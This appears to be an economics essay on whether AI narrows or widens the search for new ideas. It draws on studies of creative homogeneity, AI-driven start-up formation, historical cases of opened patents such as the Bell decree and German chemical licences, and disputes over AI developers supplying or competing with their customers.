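In experiments on creative work, AI seems to narrow the range of ideas slightly. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of people who created things with AI and found a small loss of diversity, which was larger when the task limited what people could sensibly suggest. A conference paper on the same studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, estimates the loss at about a third of a standard deviation. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT made people's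 individual stories more creative but the whole collection less varied.

Using models from several developers may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and asked for 50 responses to each. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists, with similarity scores near 1 for responses that mean almost the same thing. For a typical model and request, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

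*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer and colleagues too found a river in 80.5% of 750 responses about time, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

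The larger gap in this evidence is that Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison. People asked for a metaphor about time might also think of a river. The scores also measure similar wording rather than correlated success, so a score of 0.8 is not an estimate of ρ in the formula above. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied. Users who prompt for variety can therefore get some of what is missing from a closed model without retraining it.

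Evidence from science is mixed. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But when Hao and colleagues mapped papers by topic and compared batches of AI and non-AI research, the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. Papers that built on the same AI research were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that built on the same non-AI research. AI use was most common where data were plentiful, which may have drawn researchers away from questions with little data.

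Most of those papers used older kinds of machine learning, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their measure also compares batches of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would without AI. If AI lets scientists write many more papers, the total could cover more topics even though AI-assisted research is more tightly clustered.

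AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had the opposite effect. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. It found no similar shift yet in early drug development.

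In this case, one company's model widened the search by predicting missing information about neglected proteins, which researchers then used to pursue their own questions. A chatbot that also suggests the questions could have a different effect. The diversity of research may therefore depend less on how many people control a model than on whether it supplies missing information or suggests to everyone what to try next.

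### More start-ups with smaller teams

AI can also increase the number of attempts by making it cheaper to start a company. Two recent studies of American firms found that it has probably done so. Both compared places or industries by how much of their work AI could help with, before and after tools such as ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied company formation in 8,665 industry-state combinations, using databases of start-ups likely to seek venture capital. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) counted new firms of all kinds in narrowly defined industries. It ranked the industries by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks done there. The table compares the half of each sample more exposed to AI with the other half.

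| Change after AI tools spread | Gupta and colleagues | Bena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | 6% higher | just over 20% higher |
| Employees per new start-up | 7% lower | nearly 25% lower |
| Total employment in new firms | 5% higher | 7% higher |

The two estimates of entry differ partly because the studies count different firms and compare different groups. Bena and colleagues also looked at official applications to start a business, which are available only for broad sectors, and found an increase of 3.8%. In their narrower classification, more than half of all industries had no measurable exposure to AI, so the 20% figure largely compares industries such as software with industries such as mining. These industries could have diverged after 2022 for reasons other than AI. Bena and colleagues found that recovery from the pandemic didn't explain the result, and they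 got similar results when they measured exposure with Microsoft's Copilot instead of Claude.

New firms also appeared in more places. In the more exposed industries, entry became about 16% less concentrated by county and grew most outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of venture capital. It also grew more in counties with fewer specialists in the industry. This fits the idea that AI can partly replace the investors and experienced staff whom founders used to find only in a few cities. Founders increasingly came from technical jobs and were less likely to have been managers, but they had earned about as much as earlier founders, so there is little sign that AI attracted weaker founders.

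Investors changed their behaviour too. Gupta and colleagues found that venture capital firms with more exposure to AI made first investments that were 12% smaller on average, and made about 7% more of them. These firms spread about the same money over more investments, which is close to what Nelson advised for when prototypes are cheap.

#### What happened to existing start-ups

Gupta and colleagues also followed 94,789 start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimated that a "fully exposed" start-up, one where AI could help with every task, cut employment by about 8%. It made 64% more code contributions on GitHub and was 21% more likely to receive venture capital. Its chance of ranking among the start-ups with the highest sales rose by 20% to 25%.

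Hardly any start-up is fully exposed to AI. On average, AI could help with 31% of a start-up's tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For two start-ups one standard deviation apart, the estimates imply a difference of only about 0.8% in employment, 5% or 6% in code contributions and 2% in the chance of funding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that more code doesn't guarantee more finished software. The sales figures are more relevant to growth, but Gupta and colleagues could match fewer than half of the start-ups to sales records.

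Existing start-ups lost about as many jobs as new ones created, so total start-up employment in the more exposed markets barely changed. Bena and colleagues also found more employment in firms less than two years old, but no clear change in older firms.

#### More entry is not the same as more exploration

Neither study shows how many of the new firms will survive or invent anything useful. By the formula for correlated attempts, increasing the number of independent start-ups from 100 to 120 raises the expected best from about 2.51 to 2.57, and a correlation of only 0.05 among the 120 would cancel that gain. The extra firms would still be worth having if they served different customers, but their number alone is weak evidence that anyone will find a better idea.

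The new firms often use the same companies' AI. Bena and colleagues searched websites, job advertisements and interviews for the AI tools that start-ups used in their own work. OpenAI's products accounted for 49% of the mentions and Anthropic's for 22%, and the rest were GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's products. Among start-ups that sold AI products, only 1.3% built basic models or the infrastructure for them. About 44% depended heavily on outside AI services and another 51% did to some extent. Many had added their own data or software, so their products could be quite different even when they used the same model.

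These studies support wide use of AI more directly than they support open weights, because most of the tools were closed. Founders in places with little venture capital started companies without having their own copy of a model. Supporters of concentrated control can fairly say that a few developers supplied the technology for these experiments. But the founders depended on those developers to keep supplying it, and Bena and colleagues conclude that governments should focus on making access reliable.

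Open weights could allow experiments that customers of a closed model can't run, such as changing how the model works or training it on data that must stay on site. They may also have helped these founders indirectly by holding down the price of closed models. Neither study can measure these effects, because neither compares founders who could alter and run their own model with founders who could only use a closed one.

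## What happened when controlled technologies were opened

Founders who run their own model and founders who rent one are hard to compare, because each founder chose which to do. Some better tests come from past cases in which a court, a government or a rival opened a technology that one owner had controlled. Researchers can check whether later inventors built on that technology more than on similar ones that stayed closed.

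Most of these studies count *citations*, the references in a patent or paper to earlier work. Inventors have to cite a relevant patent even after its owner has lost the right to charge for it, so the counts from before and after that loss are comparable. But a citation doesn't show that the later invention was worth anything.

### Bell's patents become free

In the mid-1950s, AT&T's Bell System ran 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its manufacturer, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to split off Western Electric. The case ended in January 1956 with a *consent decree*, a settlement that kept the company intact but made it license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large firms that already had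 agreements with Bell. The decree also barred Bell from any business outside telecommunications.

The antitrust decree against Bell freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 of the older ones with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. From 1955, when firms could see the settlement coming, until 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17% more than the 11.5 expected without the decree. The increase was 32% among individual inventors and young, small firms, and 6% among everyone else.

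The main doubt is whether Bell's patents would have become more useful anyway as electronics grew rapidly. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had access to the patents through earlier agreements, and they did not start citing Bell more, which suggests that the decree caused the increase among other companies. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another analysis of the same decree, estimates that citations increased by 7%.

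Bell had opened the transistor earlier, on different terms. In April 1952 it invited about 40 companies to a nine-day course on how transistors work and how to make them. More than 30 then bought licences for a $25,000 advance on future royalties. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that patents building on the transistor then jumped, especially in other fields of technology. The firms that attended the course responded most relative to their earlier patenting, but firms that had not attended accounted for most of the increase.

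Cutting the royalty didn't raise the numbers further. Bell had charged 5% of a transistor's selling price, then 2% from 1953, and nothing after the decree. Any firm could get a licence on standard terms and learn how to use the technology, and that seems to have mattered more. This is good evidence for a middle course in which the owner keeps control but can't choose its customers. It is weaker evidence about price, because a 5% royalty is small next to the premium that closed AI models have often carried over open-weight ones.

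### Why telephone equipment gained little

The government had wanted to open the market for telephone equipment, but nearly all the extra citations came from other industries. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could now use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In fields such as measuring instruments, Bell supplied technology but sold no products, so newcomers could reach customers.

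Watzinger and colleagues kept this conclusion in the 2020 published version of the study, but the 2017 figures for young and small inventors support it less firmly than its wording suggests. The table shows percentage increases calculated from their estimates.

| Field of the later patent | Expected citations a year per 100 Bell patents | Extra citations after the decree | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
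| Outside telecommunications | 3.5 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Telecommunications | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% |

The proportional increase is about the same in both fields, but the estimate for telecommunications is too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. Small outsiders patented so little telephone equipment before the decree that even a one-third increase added very few patents. That low starting point is consistent with Bell having shut them out, but it is harder to prove that the decree failed to help them.

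Better evidence comes from 1984, when a second lawsuit separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of the business, leaving them free to buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of equipment makers rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. American patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%), and the patents covered a wider range of technical approaches.

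Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but its number of top inventions did not fall, and other companies' patenting rose by far more than Bell's declined. Telephone regulation and patent law also changed around 1984, but Watzinger and Schnitzer think these changes are unlikely to explain the result. They found a similar rise of 15% in oil technology after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. Free access to a technology therefore seems to help firms much more when they can also reach customers.

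### German chemistry after the First World War

Before the First World War, German firms dominated the American market for synthetic dyes and drugs. The United States confiscated their patents during the war, and from 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 enemy-owned chemical patents to American firms. This was *compulsory licensing*, in which a government lets others use an invention without its owner's consent.

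*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which included at least one licensed patent. After 1918, patenting by American inventors rose 20% to 25% more in those fields than in the others. Wartime tariffs and better scientific training can't easily explain the difference, because they affected the whole industry.

American firms chose which patents to license and may have chosen fields that were about to grow. Moser and Voena therefore also compared fields by how many confiscated patents were available, whether or not anyone licensed them, and got similar results. French inventors, who couldn't get these licences, did not patent more in the licensed fields.

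The gains took most of a decade to appear, becoming clear in patents granted from 1927, and were largest in the 1930s. The German patents left out a good deal of what a patent is supposed to explain. BASF had described the temperatures and pressures of its ammonia process but avoided details about the catalyst. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machines as well as its patents but still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. A licence held by Du Pont raised the firm's later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another company, which suggests that people learned mainly by making the product.

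### When judges cancel a patent

The most convincing comparison uses the random assignment of judges at the American appeals court for patent cases. Three judges hear each case, and some judges are more inclined than others to declare a patent invalid. Of two equally good patents, one can therefore be upheld and the other invalidated because different judges heard the cases.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this to estimate that cancelling a patent raises later citations to it by about 50% on average. The increase begins only after two years, so publicity from the trial probably doesn't explain it. For most patents, cancellation had no clear effect. Citations rose in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase also came entirely from patents that large firms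 had owned. Small firms began to build on these patents after they were cancelled.

Patents that reach this court are unusually valuable, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to ordinary patents. Galasso and Schankerman also point out that cancelling an existing patent is different from never granting it, which matters for all of these cases.

They use a small model to show why control can either block later work or help it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms could each spend 8 to develop an improvement worth either 10 or 15. The two firms know which it is, but the owner of the original technology doesn't. If both firms develop it, each has an even chance of winning the patent on it, so both expect to lose money. Without an owner to coordinate them, each firm invests with probability

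*p* = 2(*v* − *s*)/*v*

where *v* is the improvement's value and *s* its cost. When it is worth 10, each firm invests 40% of the time, and there is a 36% chance that neither does. An owner can prevent this by licensing only one firm. But it may ask for too much. Both types of firm will accept a fee of 2, while only a firm with an improvement worth 15 will pay 7.

| Chance that the improvement is worth 15 | Fee the owner asks | Chance someone develops it, with an owner | Chance without an owner |
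|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 7 | 50% | 82% |

The owner charges a low fee when valuable improvements are rare, and control helps in that case. But if valuable improvements are common, the owner risks charging a high fee, and the less valuable ones never get made. An AI developer setting terms for thousands of unfamiliar products has the same problem, because the firms building them know more about their value than it does. The court evidence suggests that such bargains fail mostly between large owners and small users.

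### Gene data and laboratory mice

Around 2000, the private company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were racing to sequence human DNA. Celera restricted the use of genes it had sequenced first and charged companies for access. Williams explains that this control lasted at most two years for any gene, because it ended once the public project sequenced the same gene and published the result.

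*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. Later research and product development on Celera's genes was 20% to 30% lower. The gap persisted after those genes became free, possibly because researchers had already built up knowledge and methods around other genes. The main doubt is whether Celera's genes were less promising to begin with.

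Patents on genes seem to have been less harmful. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found that the patents had no measurable effect on follow-on research. This may be because a patent application publishes the gene's sequence, whereas Celera restricted the data itself. That restriction makes Celera the closer parallel to a closed AI model, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

Du Pont controlled two important kinds of genetically engineered mice, including one designed to develop cancer. It limited how scientists could share the mice and claimed rights over some of their discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that removed most of these restrictions for academic research. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers that built on these mice with those that built on other engineered mice, before and after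 the agreements.

Follow-on research increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored more varied questions. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field. These findings are more direct evidence that opening a technology can widen the search for ideas than the business formation figures are. But they concern academics, who earn their reputations by publishing something new. A company might use the same freedom to copy a product that already sells.

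### Watt's engine and the Cornish engineers

James Watt's steam engine is the most famous supposed case of a patent that held back progress, and historians still disagree about it. In 1769 Watt patented a separate condenser that saved a great deal of coal, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a share of their fuel savings and sued engineers who built rival engines. Nagler and colleagues cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr and the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who argue that the patent delayed better engines, including high-pressure steam engines.

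Cornwall's experience after 1800 seems to support them. The county's mines had to bring in coal by sea, so using less of it was important. From 1811 they published monthly reports on how much water each engine pumped per bushel of coal and how it was designed. Engineers copied the designs that worked. Richard Trevithick left his high-pressure pumping engine of 1812 unpatented, and others improved it. Alessandro Nuvolari describes this in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004). By the early 1840s, the average engine in the reports did roughly three times as much work with the same amount of coal.

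However, for about a decade after Watt's patent expired in 1800, the performance of Cornish engines stagnated or even fell, partly because Boulton and Watt's skilled staff had left. It improved once engineers began sharing results. George Selgin and John Turner add in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011) that the patent didn't cover high-pressure engines that worked without a condenser, and that people had good reason to fear boiler explosions. Boulton had also wanted the patent extended before he committed his money, so without the extension the Watt engine might have spread later.

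The Cornish engineers could share their designs without losing income because they earned fees for building engines, and a good result in the monthly report brought them more work. Many investors held shares in several mines and gained when all the mines burned less coal. Firms that sell the design itself don't have these reasons to give it away.

### AlphaFold: open, restricted, then copied

AlphaFold is a recent case involving AI. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 how accurately AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes. It published the code and weights in July 2021, the same day that a university team published a rival system, RoseTTAFold. A public database of predicted structures followed a week later and grew to more than 200 million entries the next year. DeepMind limited the weights to non-commercial use until early 2022.

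Hill and Stein found that basic research then grew faster on proteins whose structure had been unknown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five Years of Impact* (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That evidence is weaker than Hill and Stein's, which compares proteins instead of scientists, because productive laboratories may also be quicker to adopt new tools. Neither result isolates the effect of open weights, since most biologists needed only the predictions, which DeepMind could have published without releasing the model.

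AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 on much stricter terms. It also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it commercially valuable, and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using it to design medicines. Scientists could make a small number of non-commercial predictions each day on a website, but they couldn't download the model or test most drug-like molecules. Many protested that the journal *Nature* had published a result they couldn't check. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied.

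By then others were rebuilding AlphaFold 3. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. Both were nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. ByteDance and the OpenFold consortium, which includes drug companies, also produced versions. DeepMind's restrictions therefore gave it a lead of about six months over models that a drug company could download and adapt.

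The copies came quickly because *Nature* had published a detailed description of the method, the training data were mostly public, and the computing was affordable for a university team or a start-up. None of these conditions holds for the largest language models. The episode also fits the theory that developers restrict a model when they have more to gain from selling it or its products. DeepMind gave away the version mainly useful for basic science and held back the one its sister company could use to make drugs.

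### Would the makers have invested anyway?

All these studies begin after someone has made the invention. They can't show whether Bell would have paid for Bell Labs, or Celera for its sequencing machines, if the company had expected to lose control of the results. Williams compares Celera's genes with a world in which they were always public, which assumes that someone else would have sequenced them just as soon.

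As a rough calculation, suppose firms complete 90 of every 100 worthwhile projects when they expect to keep control, and each project leads to 100 units of later research. If openness raises that to 120 units but firms complete only 75 projects, total later research is 9,000 units in both cases. Losing one project in six therefore cancels a 20% gain in later research per project. With Galasso and Schankerman's 50% gain, one in three would have to be lost. The calculation leaves out the lower prices that openness brings, which count in its favor, and the direct value of the lost inventions, which counts against it.

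A few of the studies looked at what the original owners did next and found little damage. Bell built slightly less on its own patents, but this decline was smaller than the increase among other firms. Staff at Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, perhaps because German firms now faced stronger competitors. Scientists created as many new engineered mice after the NIH agreements as before.

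Each of these owners had a reason to keep inventing that an AI developer may lack. Regulators set Bell's telephone rates to give it a return on its investment, so it could recover research costs from customers who had no other telephone company. The decree also let it charge reasonable royalties on later patents. German firms lost their American patents because of a war and had no reason to expect such losses regularly. Academics create mice for their own research and don't need to sell them. A developer that depends on selling access to its models has no regulated monopoly to cover its research costs.

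Bell did care about losing control when it could avoid it. The free licences covered only patents issued by January 1956. Watzinger and colleagues found that, from early 1955, Bell's pending patents were issued more slowly than other firms', apparently because Bell was delaying them past the cut-off. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. An owner that expects to lose control may therefore change what it works on, or how much it reveals, without spending less on research.

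The main difficulty with compulsory licensing as a general policy is that it can weaken the incentive to innovate. Brazil and Thailand have used it to obtain cheaper HIV drugs, and the American company Merck objected that Brazil's decision would harm patients who need future treatments. In Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit's theory, which Watzinger and colleagues discuss, licensing helps followers catch up but shortens the leader's profitable lead. Outside telecommunications, the Bell decree helped followers without this drawback, because Bell sold nothing there and the newcomers kept full patent rights over their own inventions. A rule that every developer must release every frontier model would help followers but also shorten the leaders' profitable lead.

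Governments could reduce the harm by requiring a licence at a reasonable fee, as the decree did for Bell's later patents, or by opening only older models. Opening only older models would do developers little harm, but it would also achieve little in coding, where open-weight models have largely caught up. It would achieve more in long or scientific tasks.

### From patents to model weights

Opening an AI model could have a larger or smaller effect than freeing a patent. Du Pont's chemists needed years to make good indigo from a German patent, while a firm that downloads a model's weights can use the same model as its developer as soon as it loads them onto suitable chips. The gains should therefore come sooner. But weights don't reveal how to train the next model, so firms that want to compete at the frontier still need the kind of know-how that Winthrop lacked.

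Most firms can already pay to use closed models, so publishing the weights would be a smaller change than in some of the historical cases, where small inventors may have been unable to get a licence at all. The 17% to 50% increases therefore can't serve as forecasts for AI, and they are increases in patents and papers, not in economic growth.

Small and new firms responded most to the freed Bell patents and the court rulings, while large firms could usually negotiate access for themselves. If the same is true of AI, open weights will matter most to firms too small to bargain over terms, and least to the big companies that provide most of an AI developer's revenue.

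## When the supplier is also a competitor

Small firms that can't bargain over terms also take a risk when they build a product around another company's model, because that company may later raise the model's price or start selling a similar product itself. Founders who expect this may decide not to build the product.

### Spending first and bargaining later

Suppose a start-up would have to spend 5 adapting a model to a new use, and would then earn 8 after paying the developer's current fee. Once the start-up has spent the 5, it can't get the money back, so the developer can raise its fee to take half of the 8. The start-up will pay, because keeping 4 is better than closing down with nothing. But founders who foresee this won't spend 5 to keep 4, so a product that would have earned 3 more than it cost is never built. Economists call this problem *hold-up*.

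The developer loses too, since it collects no fees from a product that is never built. It would gain by promising to leave the start-up at least 5, if the start-up believed the promise. A developer with thousands of customers has some reason to keep its word, because its other customers would notice if it didn't, but it has less reason once it wants the start-up's market for itself.

The developer can take more when it is harder for the start-up to leave. If switching to an equally good model costs 1, the developer can't take more than 1 without losing the start-up as a customer, and the start-up keeps at least 7. The project goes ahead as long as switching costs no more than 3.

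Sudden price increases don't seem to have been common so far, since sellers have tended to keep closed models at their launch prices. But a developer can also harm a customer by withholding its next model.

### When it pays to cut off a rival

*Foreclosure* means making it harder for a rival to compete by refusing to supply it, supplying it late or giving it something worse. A developer that does this gives up revenue, so it has to win enough of the rival's customers to make up for the loss. Suppose it earns $2 on each customer of an application firm that uses its model, and would earn $10 on each customer of its own application. Cutting off the firm pays if more than 20% of the firm's customers move to the developer's product. If the firm can switch to another good model, few of them will move, and most of the harm will fall on the developer.

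Robert Bork and other lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that even a monopolist seldom gains from shutting out competitors. If a rival's application is worth 12 to a customer and the developer's own is worth 10, the developer can earn more by charging the rival nearly 12 for the model than by selling its own application for 10. This argument assumes that the developer knows what each application is worth and can charge accordingly, and that the rival will never make models. The second assumption is doubtful in AI, because a successful application firm has customers, data and money that could help it train its own model.

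### One markup or two

*Vertical integration* means one company owns successive stages of production, such as a model and the application built on it. It prevents hold-up between the stages, because a company has nothing to gain by overcharging itself. It can also lower the price.

Suppose a developer without competitors sells its model to an application firm that also has none. Demand for the application is P = 100 − Q, and neither firm has any costs. If the developer charges *w* per unit, the application firm earns most by charging customers (100 + *w*)/2. It therefore buys (100 − *w*)/2 units, and the developer earns most by setting *w* at 50. Customers pay 75 and buy 25 units. The developer earns 1,250 and the application firm 625. A single company that owned both would lower the price to 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, which is more than the two firms' combined 1,875.

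| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Combined profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive monopolists | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 312.5 | 2,187.5 |
| One integrated firm | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| A monopoly developer and competing application firms | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| The same, after an improvement that changes demand to P = 120 − Q | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

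Competition among application firms removes the second markup as effectively as a merger does. So does a contract in which the developer supplies the model at cost in return for a fixed payment. Any payment between 1,250 and 1,875 leaves both firms at least as well off as before, and customers pay 50. Charging by the token, by contrast, leaves both markups in place. Integration therefore lowers prices mainly where both stages have market power and the firms can't agree on a fixed-payment contract.

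The merger's benefit has to outweigh any harm from discouraging new firms. Suppose that without a merger, several application firms would eventually enter and improve the product as in the last row, sharing the profit in a way that paid for their work, and that a merger would keep them out. The merger then adds 1,562.5 a year until they would have arrived and subtracts 1,650 a year after that. Over ten years, without discounting, the merger is a net gain only if the new firms would have taken more than about five years to appear. In a market where start-ups arrive within months, a merger that kept them out would probably do more harm than good. If the merger would not keep them out, customers get the lower price at once and the improvement later.

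### Integration among AI companies

Korinek and Vipra see the same trade-off in AI. They expect integrated companies to save on markups, reduce hold-up and control quality better. But they warn that these companies can also shut rivals out of essential inputs or routes to customers, leaving fewer independent firms to try new ideas.

Some companies that offer AI models also make chips or sell applications. Google designs its own AI chips, and the chip maker Nvidia offers models. Google and Microsoft have also built AI into their office software, where it competes with products from firms that rent models. Some companies get similar influence through contracts. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since rented computing from Oracle and others. Early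 access to a model can also favour some customers over their competitors. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before its general release.

Competition authorities have examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers but have seldom blocked anything. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, then cleared it. In March 2025 it concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law.

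Authorities acted faster when a company closed off a route to customers. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that excluded other companies' general-purpose chatbots, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems built for other purposes. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms during an investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case.

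### OpenAI and Cursor

Programming tools are the clearest example of AI developers entering their customers' market. Cursor sells a tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. OpenAI supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years but also sells its own programming tool, Codex. Anthropic sells one too, Claude Code.

In June 2026 SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). On August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. It also said it would not provide future models, including Astra, which it released the next month. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract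 gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it had given the longest notice the contract allowed.

OpenAI said it pulled its models from Cursor, which SpaceX owns, because it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as part of a long feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

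It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's decision to withhold its best model from a direct competitor was foreclosure. A developer with a reasonable fear of distillation would refuse to supply a competitor's subsidiary, but so would one that wanted more customers for Codex. Customers cannot check which motive mattered more.

The immediate damage to Cursor was probably small. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and that 5% could include a larger share of the difficult work. Still, Cursor offered other models, including Grok 4.5, which it had released in July with SpaceX's AI division. A start-up that relied on OpenAI and had no rich parent company would have been in far more trouble.

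Such a firm may also get less notice. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to acquire Windsurf, another programming start-up, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf had been buying. Windsurf said it had less than five days to prepare, compared with eleven weeks for Cursor.

A developer that stops supplying models to start-ups bought by its rivals affects start-ups that nobody has tried to buy yet. Suppose a start-up is worth 10 to a rival if the supply continues, but only 7 if it stops. A rival that expects the supply to stop will bid no more than 7, and the developer may be able to buy the start-up for less. Founders and investors who hope to sell a company one day then have less reason to start or fund one, because they can expect a lower price.

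### What a supplier can learn from prompts

A supplier can also harm a customer that has to reveal its plans to use the model. Prompts may contain unfinished code, designs or research. The supplier's employees could read them, or the supplier could train its next model on them. It could also count which uses are growing fastest and build a product for the largest of them, which wouldn't require anyone's secrets.

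Even a modest risk of a leak can change a firm's behaviour. Suppose an idea is worth 100 to a firm without AI and 120 with it. If a leak would destroy all of that value, the firm should keep the idea away from the model if it thinks the chance of a leak is more than one in six. If a leak would destroy only half the value, the threshold rises to one in three. Firms therefore have the most reason to withhold work whose value depends on being first.

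Mathematical research is work of this kind, and a dispute about it began in September 2026. OpenAI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, by showing that the equations can produce infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using several AI models, including OpenAI's, to work on closely related problems.

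Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives Buckmaster's account. On August 15 the pair obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, using an approach that almost nobody else was pursuing. They had been putting their drafts into Codex. On September 3 Buckmaster heard through Alpöge that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them, and says he got no answer about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation.

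OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw any of the pair's work before it was published, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company began on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. It says the proofs differ significantly, and that its agents solved a version of the Euler problem without the outside force that the pair had used. At first it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

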